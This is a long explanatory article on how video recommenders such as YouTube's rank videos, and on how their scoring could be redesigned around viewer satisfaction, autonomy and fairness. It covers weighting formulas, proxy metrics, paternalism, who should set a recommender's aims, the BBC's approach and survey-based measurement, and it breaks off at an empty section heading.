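# Redesigning a video recommendation system around ethical objectives: engagement, user autonomy and fairness

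## How a video recommender decides what to show

A video recommender is software that chooses the few videos on a platform to show each viewer, and in what order. On YouTube it fills the homepage, the "Up next" panel beside a playing video and Shorts, the feed of short vertical videos. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the system, wrote in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations account for more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do. The French version of the post, Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021), gives the share as more than half of all views. Google's engineers have described parts of the system in published papers, and other large platforms follow much the same sequence of steps.

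### From billions of videos to one ranked list

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview reported by the marketing news site PPC Land that the system builds a new ranking for each viewer when they open the app, using their watch history, the time of day and their device. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into four stages: candidate generation, prediction, ranking and re-ranking.

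Candidate generation first cuts the catalogue to a few hundred videos using methods that need less computation, because no platform can run a large model over billions of videos while a viewer waits. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that ran several of these methods side by side. One matched the topic of the video on screen, another found videos that people often watched along with it, and a third used the viewer's history.

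YouTube has since added a method built on Gemini, Google's language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how each video gets a short string of code words computed from its content. The model takes roughly the last hundred videos a viewer watched and generates the codes of videos the viewer may choose next. It is trained on videos that people clicked, and a "handcrafted reward" determines which clicks enter the training data more often. A video that no method nominates never reaches the later stages, so the choice of method directly affects creators. The new model drew on 2.6 times as many different long videos as the older one, and 13 times as many different Shorts, to make up 95% of what it showed.

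In the prediction stage, a larger model estimates how the viewer would respond to each candidate. Zhao and colleagues' model estimated the probability of each yes-or-no action, such as a click, like or dismissal, and the expected value of quantities such as time spent. It assessed each candidate separately. Comparing candidates in pairs or whole lists might have given more varied recommendations, but it would have required too much computing at YouTube's scale.

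People click on the top video partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on click logs tends to reproduce the previous ranking. Its own rankings then feed into the next model's training data. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network to estimate how much of the response came from a video's position, which left the main network to estimate the viewer's interest. They still called reducing such biases an open question.

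Each candidate now has several predictions attached, in different units, and sorting requires a single number. The rule that produces it is the scoring formula, most simply a weighted sum:

score(u, v) = w₁·s₁(u, v) + w₂·s₂(u, v) + … + wₖ·sₖ(u, v)

In this formula, u is the viewer, v is the candidate video and k is the number of behaviours the model predicts. Each sᵢ(u, v) is one prediction, such as the probability that u clicks on v or the minutes that u would watch. Each wᵢ is the weight on that behaviour, and a negative weight pushes down videos that the viewer would probably dismiss or report. Engineers can check the predictions against what viewers later do, but the weights are decisions about what matters. Even when engineers tune the weights by experiment, someone has to choose what the experiment should maximise.

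Wu and colleagues name Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou among the platforms with hand-built formulas. Zhao and colleagues multiplied weighted predictions together and tuned the weights by hand. If each weight is an exponent, taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to.

The social network X published its recommendation weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, lists about sixty predictions, with a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and minus 234 for a report. The report weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post. That probability is normally tiny, and the formula does not count reports already received, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

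By 2024 YouTube had replaced its own hand-built formula with small neural networks. Wu and colleagues assume that a viewer goes down the page and, at each video, clicks, skips or leaves. For a single objective they prove that the best order follows from

score(u, v) = c / (c + a) × L

where c is the probability that u clicks on v when looking at it and a is the probability that u leaves the page at that point. L, the "lift", is the future satisfaction expected after a click on v, minus the satisfaction expected if u leaves. The subtraction matters because a viewer who leaves one page may return through another. When the team set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction credited to the watch page rose by 0.2%, while the main satisfaction metric for the platform fell by 0.46%. A team that looked only at its own page would have counted this as an improvement. Where there are several objectives,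 L becomes a weighted sum of separate lifts, so weights remain part of the design.

The last step is re-ranking, in which platforms adjust the scored list as a whole, because ten high-scoring videos can make a poor page if they are nearly the same. On X, according to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. YouTube has tested a rule that stopped recommending a video after eight showings. Beaupré said that some viewers respond to a later showing, which complicates a strict cap, but he also described a viewer who had been recommended one creator's uploads 19 times without noticing. YouTube also demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, although its 2021 post does not specify at which stage.

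### Where a designer can intervene

Each stage contains a decision that someone at the platform can change, and so do the screens around it.

| Point of intervention | What the designer decides | Consequence for a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Which events count as a success: any click, a long watch, a high rating | The choice shapes both the candidates and the predictions |
| Predictions | Which behaviours or answers the model estimates | A new aim needs a prediction before it can have a weight |
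| Weights | How much each prediction adds to the score or takes from it | In a hand-built formula, a change needs no retraining of the prediction model |
| Re-ranking rules | Caps, demotions and requirements for variety | Rules can reorder only what the earlier stages supplied |
| Interface | Buttons, layout, size of thumbnails | A new or missing button changes the data that viewers can provide |
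| Defaults | Settings for people who never change them | The effect reaches almost every viewer |

Engineers who work on ranking can overlook the effect of the interface. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, as PPC Land noted, which changed an input to the ranking without changing any weight. Defaults matter because few people use controls. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a 2020 workshop where staff who ran recommenders reported that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control. The non-profit noted that better controls might attract more use. Even a tenfold increase would leave most viewers on the default settings.

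### Why platforms rank by behaviour

Engagement means viewer actions that a platform can log, such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing and returning. Much of it is made up of implicit signals, which are behaviour that the platform interprets as a sign of preference. Watch time is the main example. Explicit signals are feedback that viewers give deliberately, such as a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Engagement and explicit signals overlap, since a like is both logged and deliberate. Engineering papers also categorise signals differently. Zhao and colleagues, for example, put clicks and watching under "engagement" but likes and dismissals under "satisfaction".

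Early recommenders relied on explicit ratings from users. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet in the 1990s, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. According to Partnership on AI, most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories to personalise its pages.

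Behavioural data is plentiful, because every visit produces some, and it arrives quickly. A click is logged within seconds, whereas evidence that someone was glad they spent the evening on a platform may take weeks to appear, if it appears at all.

Revenue was another reason to focus on watch time. When YouTube explained the change in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it told creators that more watching meant happier viewers and more opportunities to earn revenue. On a platform funded by advertising, longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. But advertising cannot be the full explanation. Partnership on AI points out that engagement also dominates recommendation at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, because a service that nobody uses fails under any business model.

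Behaviour is imperfect evidence of whether a viewer liked a video. Engineers call this kind of substitute measure a proxy. Someone may click on a video and dislike it, or watch to the end waiting for a payoff that never comes, and the system will log a success in both cases.

### How platforms judge a change

Before a platform adopts a new ranking, it normally runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new ranking and others to the old one, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new ranking. Beaupré said that YouTube runs hundreds of these experiments at any given time.

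The effects are usually small. The first version of Wu and colleagues' ranking system raised their satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. The interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. All of it lay above zero, so YouTube launched the system. Only a platform with a very large audience can detect differences this small.

The comparison also has to be fair. When He and colleagues added candidates from their new model, they gave the control group an equal number of extra candidates from the best existing method, so that a bigger pool could not by itself explain the result. Views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, while measured satisfaction rose by 0.06% and 0.39%. For long videos, the gain in views was many times the gain in satisfaction, so reporting only views would have given a rather different impression.

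Wu and colleagues ran their test for about a week, which is too short to detect an effect that builds up over months. Platforms therefore also track retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Beaupré described YouTube's aim as long-term value, judged by whether people return and feel satisfied with the platform.

Retention is also an imperfect target. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on search in a short-video app, describes clicks as plentiful but superficial, and retention as closer to real satisfaction but coarse, noisy and late. Its engineers trained a model on quicker behavioural proxies instead. For instance, if a user rewrote a search query, they treated the first search as a failure and gave it a reward of zero. They were still inferring satisfaction from behaviour.

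### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube's history is an example of a platform replacing one proxy with another. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Few people watched what was on it, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Later discovery features were designed to increase views, which rewarded whatever attracted a click. By 2011, according to YouTube's 2021 post, staff had recognised that a click did not mean that anyone had watched. For example, a person looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about it before finding the match itself.

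In 2012 YouTube began using watch time to rank videos. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that YouTube first applied the change to suggested videos, announcing it in August, and later extended it to search. The new ranking favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including viewing after the recommended video. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change, arguing that viewers were getting more value.

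The announcement at the time described the effect as "primarily less clicking, more watching" but gave no figure for the lost views. Watch time rose immediately, and Business Insider later reported YouTube's statement that it had continued to grow by 50% a year. This long-run growth is weak evidence for the new ranking, since much else about online video changed in those years. The immediate changes are more informative. Views fell and watch time rose, so whether the new ranking reduced engagement depended on which of the two the company chose to count.

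Watch time had faults too. Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time". It trained a model on the responses to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* presented the turn to satisfaction as a response to clickbait, which the company had also given as a reason for adopting watch time. In 2019, YouTube would not tell journalists who asked about its newer metrics whether it had abandoned watch time (Fortune, 2019).

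The research papers describe the recommender's design at the time they were written. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking network trained to predict clicks, with each click weighted by how long the viewer watched. Three years later, Zhao and colleagues presented a system that predicted likes, dismissals and ratings as well as clicks and watch time.

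YouTube's help page on its recommendation system lists two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". On a companion page about content performance, YouTube sorts evidence about each video into appeal (whether people choose it or ignore it), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). YouTube has not published how much weight it gives each of these, on either page or elsewhere.

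YouTube says it has no set formula to publish. Beaupré said that the importance of a signal varies between people, and for the same person between moments; for example, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may matter more on a phone, where it is easier to tap. This is consistent with the system of Wu and colleagues, in which the networks also take the viewer's context and the video's topic as inputs. But engineers defined the reward those networks maximise and set the limits they work within, and YouTube could publish both. It would have to keep publishing updates for the information to remain useful. Twitter (now X) released its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the company had already updated the file of weights once by the time the institute's analysis appeared.

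## Choosing the ethical aims and settling who decides them

The weights in a scoring formula reflect somebody's view of what matters, so a redesign has to begin by stating that view. An aim such as "we should respect our users" is uncontroversial, but it is too vague for an engineer to test whether a new ranking has achieved it.

### From a wish to a testable aim

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how large companies tend to approach this work, drawing on the experience of academics and of staff at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. In its example, a news service wants readers to understand political views other than their own. The team decides that more varied recommendations would help and writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. It then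 uses the answers to train a model that can assess any list of articles.

Before building the change, the team considers possible side effects, such as people reacting against unfamiliar views. Afterwards it tests the change and negotiates with colleagues if engagement falls. It also sets limits so that later changes cannot undo the improvement unnoticed, and keeps checking that the measure still reflects the goal.

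This plan assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that more variety would make them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed, according to Stray and colleagues. A written aim should therefore name the result (tolerance) as well as the means (variety). Otherwise the team could meet its variety target without learning whether any reader had become more tolerant.

The team can apply the same process to "Respect our users." This could mean that a platform should not keep people longer than they want to stay. The team could ask viewers how much time they want to spend, compare the answers with the time they do spend, and aim to shrink the gap. Someone else might take respect to mean honest titles, or privacy, and would need a different test. Writing the aim down reveals this disagreement before anyone changes the ranking.

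Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that recommenders reduce people to measurable quantities, so building ethical principles into an algorithm, though necessary, is not enough without regulation and education. The warning about measurement is fair. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that most metrics are only proxies and that they become less reliable once important decisions depend on them, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test. But a platform will rank videos by some number anyway, so leaving the aim unwritten would hide the reduction without preventing it.

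### Three aims that can conflict

The 2024 journal version of the survey by Stray and colleagues lists 32 values under six headings, ranging from privacy to awe. Three of them show why a single "ethics score" would not work. Well-being concerns how a person's life is going, including how they feel about it. Autonomy here means a viewer's ability to direct their viewing according to aims they endorse. Fairness concerns how benefits and harms are distributed among people, including the quality of recommendations that different viewers receive and the exposure that creators get, meaning their share of viewers' attention.

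Suppose a woman with an eating disorder searches for dieting videos, subscribes to several channels and asks for more. The videos make her miserable. If the platform recommends more of them, it respects her choice but damages her well-being. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that could infer her condition would be permitted, or even obliged, to override her request, but leave the question open.

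Real cases are often less clear, because the recommender shows viewers more of a subject than they chose. Machidon cites a 2023 Amnesty International study of TikTok, which found that users who showed an interest in mental health saw a disproportionate amount of distressing content. Since looking up a subject once doesn't amount to choosing a feed full of it, a designer should check how much of the feed the viewer chose before treating the case as a conflict between autonomy and well-being.

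Fairness can conflict with both engagement and user autonomy. Suppose a viewer loves five cooking channels and gets a feed made up entirely of their videos. He chose those channels and benefits from them, but if millions of other viewers have similar feeds, a talented new cook cannot find an audience. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi describe this effect on Spotify in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*. Famous artists attract listeners to the service but make it harder for newcomers to reach those listeners. The paper also notes that recommending the safest choice may be best for each user, while some exploration would be better for users as a whole. How much exposure would be fair is a separate question, and answering it requires a formal definition.

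### What people do, say and would want on reflection

Most of these conflicts depend on what a viewer "wants", which can mean at least three things. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would want to want after thinking about it.

A viewer's behaviour, stated preferences and reflective preferences can differ, even on a single evening. Suppose she opens an app to find a recipe and watches celebrity gossip for forty minutes. Her behaviour suggests that she wants gossip, but in a survey she asks for more cooking. After some thought about how she would like to spend her evenings, she might settle on the recipe and then fifteen minutes of gossip without guilt, because reflective preferences need not be highbrow.

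Conventional recommenders rely mainly on revealed preference. Stray and colleagues list several reasons behaviour can mislead, including bias, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. For example, a viewer may choose the best of a poor selection. Surveys avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Answers depend on the wording, groups differ in how they respond, and people tend to give answers others would approve of.

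Reflective preferences are the hardest to observe, since most people have never worked them out. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) recommends trying to elicit them through surveys, structured prompts and deliberation exercises. Her reason is that a system trained to predict behaviour will favour quick, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent between people. Her argument is theoretical, although researchers have also run experiments that rank content by stated or reflective preferences.

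### When more viewing leaves the viewer worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the conflict between impulse and reflection mathematically. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

The model divides the viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do later. The reflective self benefits from the videos but gives up the time spent watching them. The platform's only aim in the model is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

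In a simplified model where a viewer continues after each video with probability r, the expected number of videos watched is 1/(1 − r).

| | Feed X | Feed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing after each video | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Expected number of videos | 10 | 4 |
| Value of each video to the reflective self | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the time for each video | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Net benefit per video | −0.2 | +0.3 |
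| Net benefit per visit | −2 | +1.2 |

A platform that ranks by engagement would choose feed X because it produces two and a half times as many views as feed Y. The viewer would be better off with feed Y, or even with no feed at all.

The full model separates the videos a viewer still gets something from and those that follow:

expected videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

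Here v is the average value of a video while the viewer is still interested, and c is the cost of the time. After each video, the viewer's interest continues with probability q. The impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Videos watched after the interest has ended take time and bring no value.

The averages for feed X could conceal a visit of this kind. With q = 0.75, p = 6/7 and v = 2.5, the viewer watches four videos worth 2.5 each and then six worth nothing. The first four bring a net benefit of 5.2, and the next six bring a net loss of 7.2. The early videos in feed X would then be better than anything in feed Y, and the viewer would gain most by stopping after the fourth. A well-timed suggestion to take a break might help more than different videos. It would make little difference to someone who was still interested,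 but it would give the reflective self a chance to leave.

In the model, a viewer who foresees a net loss stays away, so only someone who misjudges the visit would open feed X, perhaps because they remember the first four videos and forget the rest. Accurate foresight gives a viewer only limited protection. Starting from feed Y, a platform could raise p from zero to 0.5, which adds one unwanted video on average. The loss from that video, 1.2, cancels the whole benefit of the visit. If p rises any further, the viewer quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then disappear.

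This does not make "less watching" a good aim. When videos become more valuable and hold a viewer's interest for longer, viewing time and benefit rise together, and session length alone does not show whether viewing rose for this reason or because the videos became more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement works nearly as well as a direct measure of benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also note that engagement can fail as a measure even when impulse plays no part, because a long series of instructional videos can produce more viewing than one short video that would have answered the question. They prove in a model that engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but they do not estimate how many real feeds resemble feed X.

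### The charge of paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. A critic could object that someone who watches wrestling clips for an hour has shown what he likes, and that a designer who favors his wish to watch lectures instead is imposing a taste. The wish may even be the less honest of the two preferences, if he expressed it to impress whoever was asking. Pleasure is also a legitimate aim, and Stray and colleagues include entertainment in their list of values.

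One reply is that every ranking influences what viewers watch. Sorting by watch time also reflects a designer's decision about which behaviour counts, and Stray and colleagues argue that no way of combining people's preferences is free of values. This rebuts the claim that engagement is neutral, but it does not justify any particular interference.

A better reply is that a platform is not substituting its taste for a viewer's when it follows the viewer's own considered wishes and lets the viewer revise them. Similarly, a host who moves the crisps because a guest asked for help is acting on the guest's judgement. Defenders may add, correctly, that anyone can still search for a lower-ranked video, but this matters less on a service where most viewing starts from a recommendation.

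The charge still partly applies to the majority of viewers, who have expressed no wishes. The platform has to choose a default for them based on other people's answers, and that default will be wrong for some. Letting them switch back easily reduces the harm.

The case of the woman with the eating disorder is harder if she still wants the dieting videos after careful thought. Overriding her would be fully paternalistic, and only the severity of the harm could justify it. The platform would also have to infer an illness from her viewing, which would intrude on her privacy. A company that adopts such a rule should admit that it is overriding what users want and restrict the rule to serious, well-documented harms.

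### Why satisfaction cannot be the only aim

Asking viewers whether they were satisfied seems to avoid most of these difficulties, and YouTube's "valued watch time" metric relies on viewers' ratings. But even a perfect survey would miss some harms. Suppose a video falsely claims that a herbal tea cures high blood pressure. A viewer finds it clear and reassuring, honestly rates it five stars and stops taking her tablets. A recommendation system trained on such ratings would show the video to more people who are likely to believe it.

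Stray and colleagues describe an experiment in which users reported higher satisfaction with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects. A platform that pursued only satisfaction would have no reason to make the controls work.

Accuracy needs to be a separate aim that limits what the system recommends, for instance through a rule that demotes misleading videos however highly viewers rate them. It cannot be the main aim, because a true video may not benefit anyone who watches it.

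### Who should decide

Viewers have an obvious claim to decide the aims, because they live with the results and know things that the platform does not, such as whether a long session was a welcome rest or a way of avoiding work. They also differ, so a central rule would suit only some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people have trouble with nuts and others do not. But viewers have authority only over their own viewing, so they cannot settle how much attention new creators deserve.

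Companies can argue that they should choose the aims because they have the competence and the responsibility to do so. Their staff can see how a change affects millions of people, run experiments and reverse mistakes. Somebody also has to commit to one formula. Stray and colleagues point out that voting would not relieve designers of that duty, because someone must still decide what people vote on and whose votes count. But a company funded by advertising earns more from some aims than from others.

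A public body, such as a legislature or regulator, can protect people who never use the platform. Milano and colleagues identify four groups with an interest in recommendations: users, providers, the platform and society. If vaccine misinformation spreads and herd immunity falls, the harm reaches people who neither posted nor watched anything. A law can also bind all competitors, so that no company loses viewers by acting first. However, no single set of measures would suit every platform, and a government that sets the aims of a ranking gains influence over what people see.

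The remaining candidate is a panel of the people affected, including viewers and creators. Stray and colleagues discuss citizens' assemblies and "digital juries". They also describe a project in which representatives of different groups helped design a ranking that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. The main advantage of a panel is legitimacy, since people may accept a measure they helped choose but reject an equally accurate one that a company imposed.

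However, choosing the members is difficult, and a food-donation scheme is far smaller than a global video platform. Even the workshop behind Stray and colleagues' list of values shows how hard it is to choose members. About 40 people took part, and of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The organisers tried to compensate by adding ideas from African philosophy and feminist ethics, among other sources.

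These arguments support dividing the decision. Viewers have the best claim to decide aims that concern only their own viewing. Where interests conflict, a panel is well placed to propose a compromise, and a public body is well placed to set minimum protections. The company still has to write the aim down, build it into the system and answer for the result.

### The BBC's attempt to start from values

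When the BBC began building recommenders, it already had aims to work from, because its Royal Charter required it to inform, educate and entertain, and to serve all audiences. It also had people with experience of applying those values. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) points out that editors have always made recommendations by choosing what goes on a front page or in a prime-time slot.

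Editors, data scientists and product managers develop the BBC's recommenders together. Editors assemble a set of difficult items, such as politically sensitive or distressing stories, and check how a prototype handles them. They score the recommendations and add comments, which the data scientists use to adjust the model or write extra rules. A new recommender goes live only after it has met a quality threshold for several consecutive weeks.

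In 2023 the BBC still judged its live recommenders by click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that people click. Its staff had no metric for its public-service values. Editorial review could catch bad recommendations before launch, but it could not show whether the system informed or educated anyone afterwards. According to Stray and colleagues, Sweden's public broadcaster asks editors to rate each story's importance, public-service value and lifespan. This partly addresses the problem by giving the ranking a signal other than clicks.

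A public mandate does not remove commercial pressure. *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), a study of the BBC and Belgium's VRT, describes public broadcasters as balancing their mission against the market. In 2024 Tim Davie, then the BBC's director general, called for "unique algorithms to serve our values" (Digital TV Europe, 2024). Matt Brittin, a former Google executive who now holds the post, went further in August 2026, proposing a "public service algorithm" and suggesting that the BBC open up to videos made by users (Satellifacts, *BBC : le DG Matt Brittin, ex-Google*, 2026). *BBC must be an 'antidote to the algorithm'* (Pennington, 2026) covered a speech on the same theme a month later.

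Critics of the plan include Harkness (2026), in *Competing with YouTube will degrade the BBC*. Corrigan (2026), in *Start the transition early, set a date that doesn't slip back*, reported on 1 December that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had also questioned Brittin about opening iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, to local creators. That change would make the ranking much more important. The BBC's recommenders have worked with material it made or commissioned, so editors had already applied its values. With outside videos, the recommender would have to do more to apply those values.

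### A template for an aim

An aim is ready to build once the designers can answer four questions about it. The example in the table is again "respect our users", here meaning not keeping people longer than they want to stay.

| Question | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whose good? | The people the aim should benefit, including any who do not watch | Adults who watch short videos on their own account |
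| Over what period? | When the benefit should appear, and how long it should last | Six months from the change |
| By what evidence? | A measure of the result, the size of change required and a check on the measure | The typical gap between wanted and actual viewing time falls by a fifth; interviews confirm that viewers understood the question |
| What may not be sacrificed? | Guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen beyond a set limit | The share of viewers who call their visit worthwhile, exposure for new creators, and the accuracy of health and news videos |

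The example specifies viewers with their own account because a "user" in the data may be a whole family, as Milano and colleagues note. It allows six months because people can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in recommendations, according to Stray and colleagues. It includes the guardrail on worthwhile visits because the gap in viewing time would also close if everyone stopped using the app.

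## Measuring satisfaction and well-being

A team with an ethical aim needs evidence of whether its new ranking achieves that aim. Watch time cannot provide this evidence if the aim is to correct the faults of watch time, so teams usually ask viewers instead. YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou all run short surveys about individual videos and use the answers in ranking. These surveys measure satisfaction, which is how a viewer judges a video or a visit. Well-being, which is how the viewer's life is going, is much harder to connect to what a recommender does.

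### Whom to ask, when and in what words

Asking about every video would drive viewers away, so platforms ask about a sample, which should include videos that people skipped. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a survey that appears at random points in a video feed, whether the viewer watched or skipped the last video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey on Kuaishou that appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Everyone who answers the Kuaishou survey has seen enough to judge, but it will record hardly any complaints about a video that most people abandon after three seconds.

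Both surveys appear during or right after viewing, while the memory is fresh, so they cannot capture regret that comes later, as when a viewer wakes up tired after watching until two in the morning. A survey the next day could capture that regret, but by then she may not remember which videos she saw.

The wording also varies. TikTok runs two surveys, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe.

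| Platform | What the survey asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | How the viewer rates the video | One to five stars, then a reason for a low or high rating |
| Facebook Reels | How far the video matches the viewer's interests | Five points |
| Kuaishou | Whether the viewer is satisfied with the video | Satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain |
| TikTok (satisfaction) | Whether the viewer liked the video | Like, dislike or neither |
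| TikTok (suitability) | Whether the video is suitable for TikTok | Yes, no or adults only, then a reason for any objection |

These questions are not interchangeable. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three of them on one platform, with between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. The questions covered whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Likelihood of returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. Even the higher correlation means that the two measures share only about 40% of their variation.

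The pattern also depended on the video's subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, likelihood of returning was more closely related to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was more closely related to interest (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). A team that picks a question because it is easy to answer may therefore affect which kinds of video do well.

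Before launching the survey, the Meta team asked eight people to think aloud while answering, to check whether they understood the question about returning. Any platform could easily do the same. All eight people were in the United States, but the survey then ran in translation around the world.

### One answer in ten thousand views

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires receive a click. Multiplying the two gives

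0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. A person who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once in 100 days, and a video with 10,000 views would probably have no more than one answer. A billion views would still produce up to 100,000 answers. That is enough to find patterns across many people and videos, but far too few to know what one viewer thinks of one creator.

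Survey responses are often scarce. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 Google paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, also reports that viewers answered roughly 2% of surveys.

### Correcting for who answers

The few people who answer satisfaction surveys differ from those who don't. In Google's data, response rates rose with satisfaction, so averaging the answers overstated satisfaction. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a study of customer-service chats, estimated this gap by using a model to score the transcripts of all the conversations. Customers who returned a survey had a predicted satisfaction of 3.62, compared with 2.91 for those who did not.

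The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. Engineers first estimate the probability that a given viewer will answer a survey about a given video. They then give each answer a weight of

weight = 1 / P(answer | viewer, video, situation)

so that people who rarely answer count for more when they do. In the invented example below, a platform surveys two groups of equal size.

| | Frequent viewers | Occasional viewers | Both groups |
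|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who are really satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Share who answer | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 240 | 40 | 280 (70%) |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| "Satisfied" answers after weighting | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 (60%) |

The raw answers put satisfaction at 70%, and the weighted answers recover the true 60%.

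If someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering, their answer gets a weight of 1,000, and one careless tap could distort the model. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore capped the weights, accepting some bias in return for steadier results. In a live test, unsatisfying views fell most among the users who answered least often and rose slightly among those who answered most often, whose opinions had previously counted for too much.

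TikTok uses the same method. Yu and colleagues tested it on the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. They measured how often the model gave a disliked video a higher "dislike" score than another video. The correction raised this rate from 71% to 85.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Weighting can correct only for differences the platform has recorded. Suppose happy viewers answer twice as often as unhappy viewers with identical histories. Both groups receive the same weight, so the result is still too favourable. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) shows how large this error can be in a survey of life satisfaction. After ordinary weighting, 19% of people were in the most satisfied category and 2% in the least satisfied. Also correcting for the link between people's answers and their reluctance to respond changed these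 shares to 9% and 15%.

### YouTube's valued watch time

A satisfaction model predicts missing survey answers from the available ones. Engineers pair each answer with what the platform knew about the viewer, the video and the situation, then train the model on most of these pairs and test its predictions on the rest. YouTube continuously monitors its model against survey responses held back from training. But both the training and test answers come from the minority of viewers willing to respond, so this test cannot show whether the model is wrong about people who never answer.

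A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune that the company had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using viewer surveys among other evidence. Its best-known measure, valued watch time, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars. For unrated videos, a simple estimate would multiply expected watch time by the predicted probability of a high rating. A ten-minute language lesson with a 90% chance of a high rating would be worth nine valued minutes, and a half-hour compilation of accidents with a 20% chance would be worth six. The lesson would therefore rank above the compilation, reversing their order by expected watch time.

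If people watched an hour of the compilation, however, it would be worth twelve valued minutes and overtake the lesson. The measure discounts minutes that viewers do not value but still rewards length. It also counts four and five stars equally and counts three stars as zero. YouTube has not said whether it combines time and ratings this way, and its description of the model includes no accuracy figures.

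YouTube's surveys also ask viewers why they gave a low or high rating, for instance whether a video was inspirational or meaningful, which could help a team distinguish kinds of satisfaction. According to PPC Land, YouTube also learned from survey feedback that viewers were seeing the same recommendations too often. Search Engine Journal reports that Beaupré, the YouTube director, told creators the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

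### Meta's interest survey

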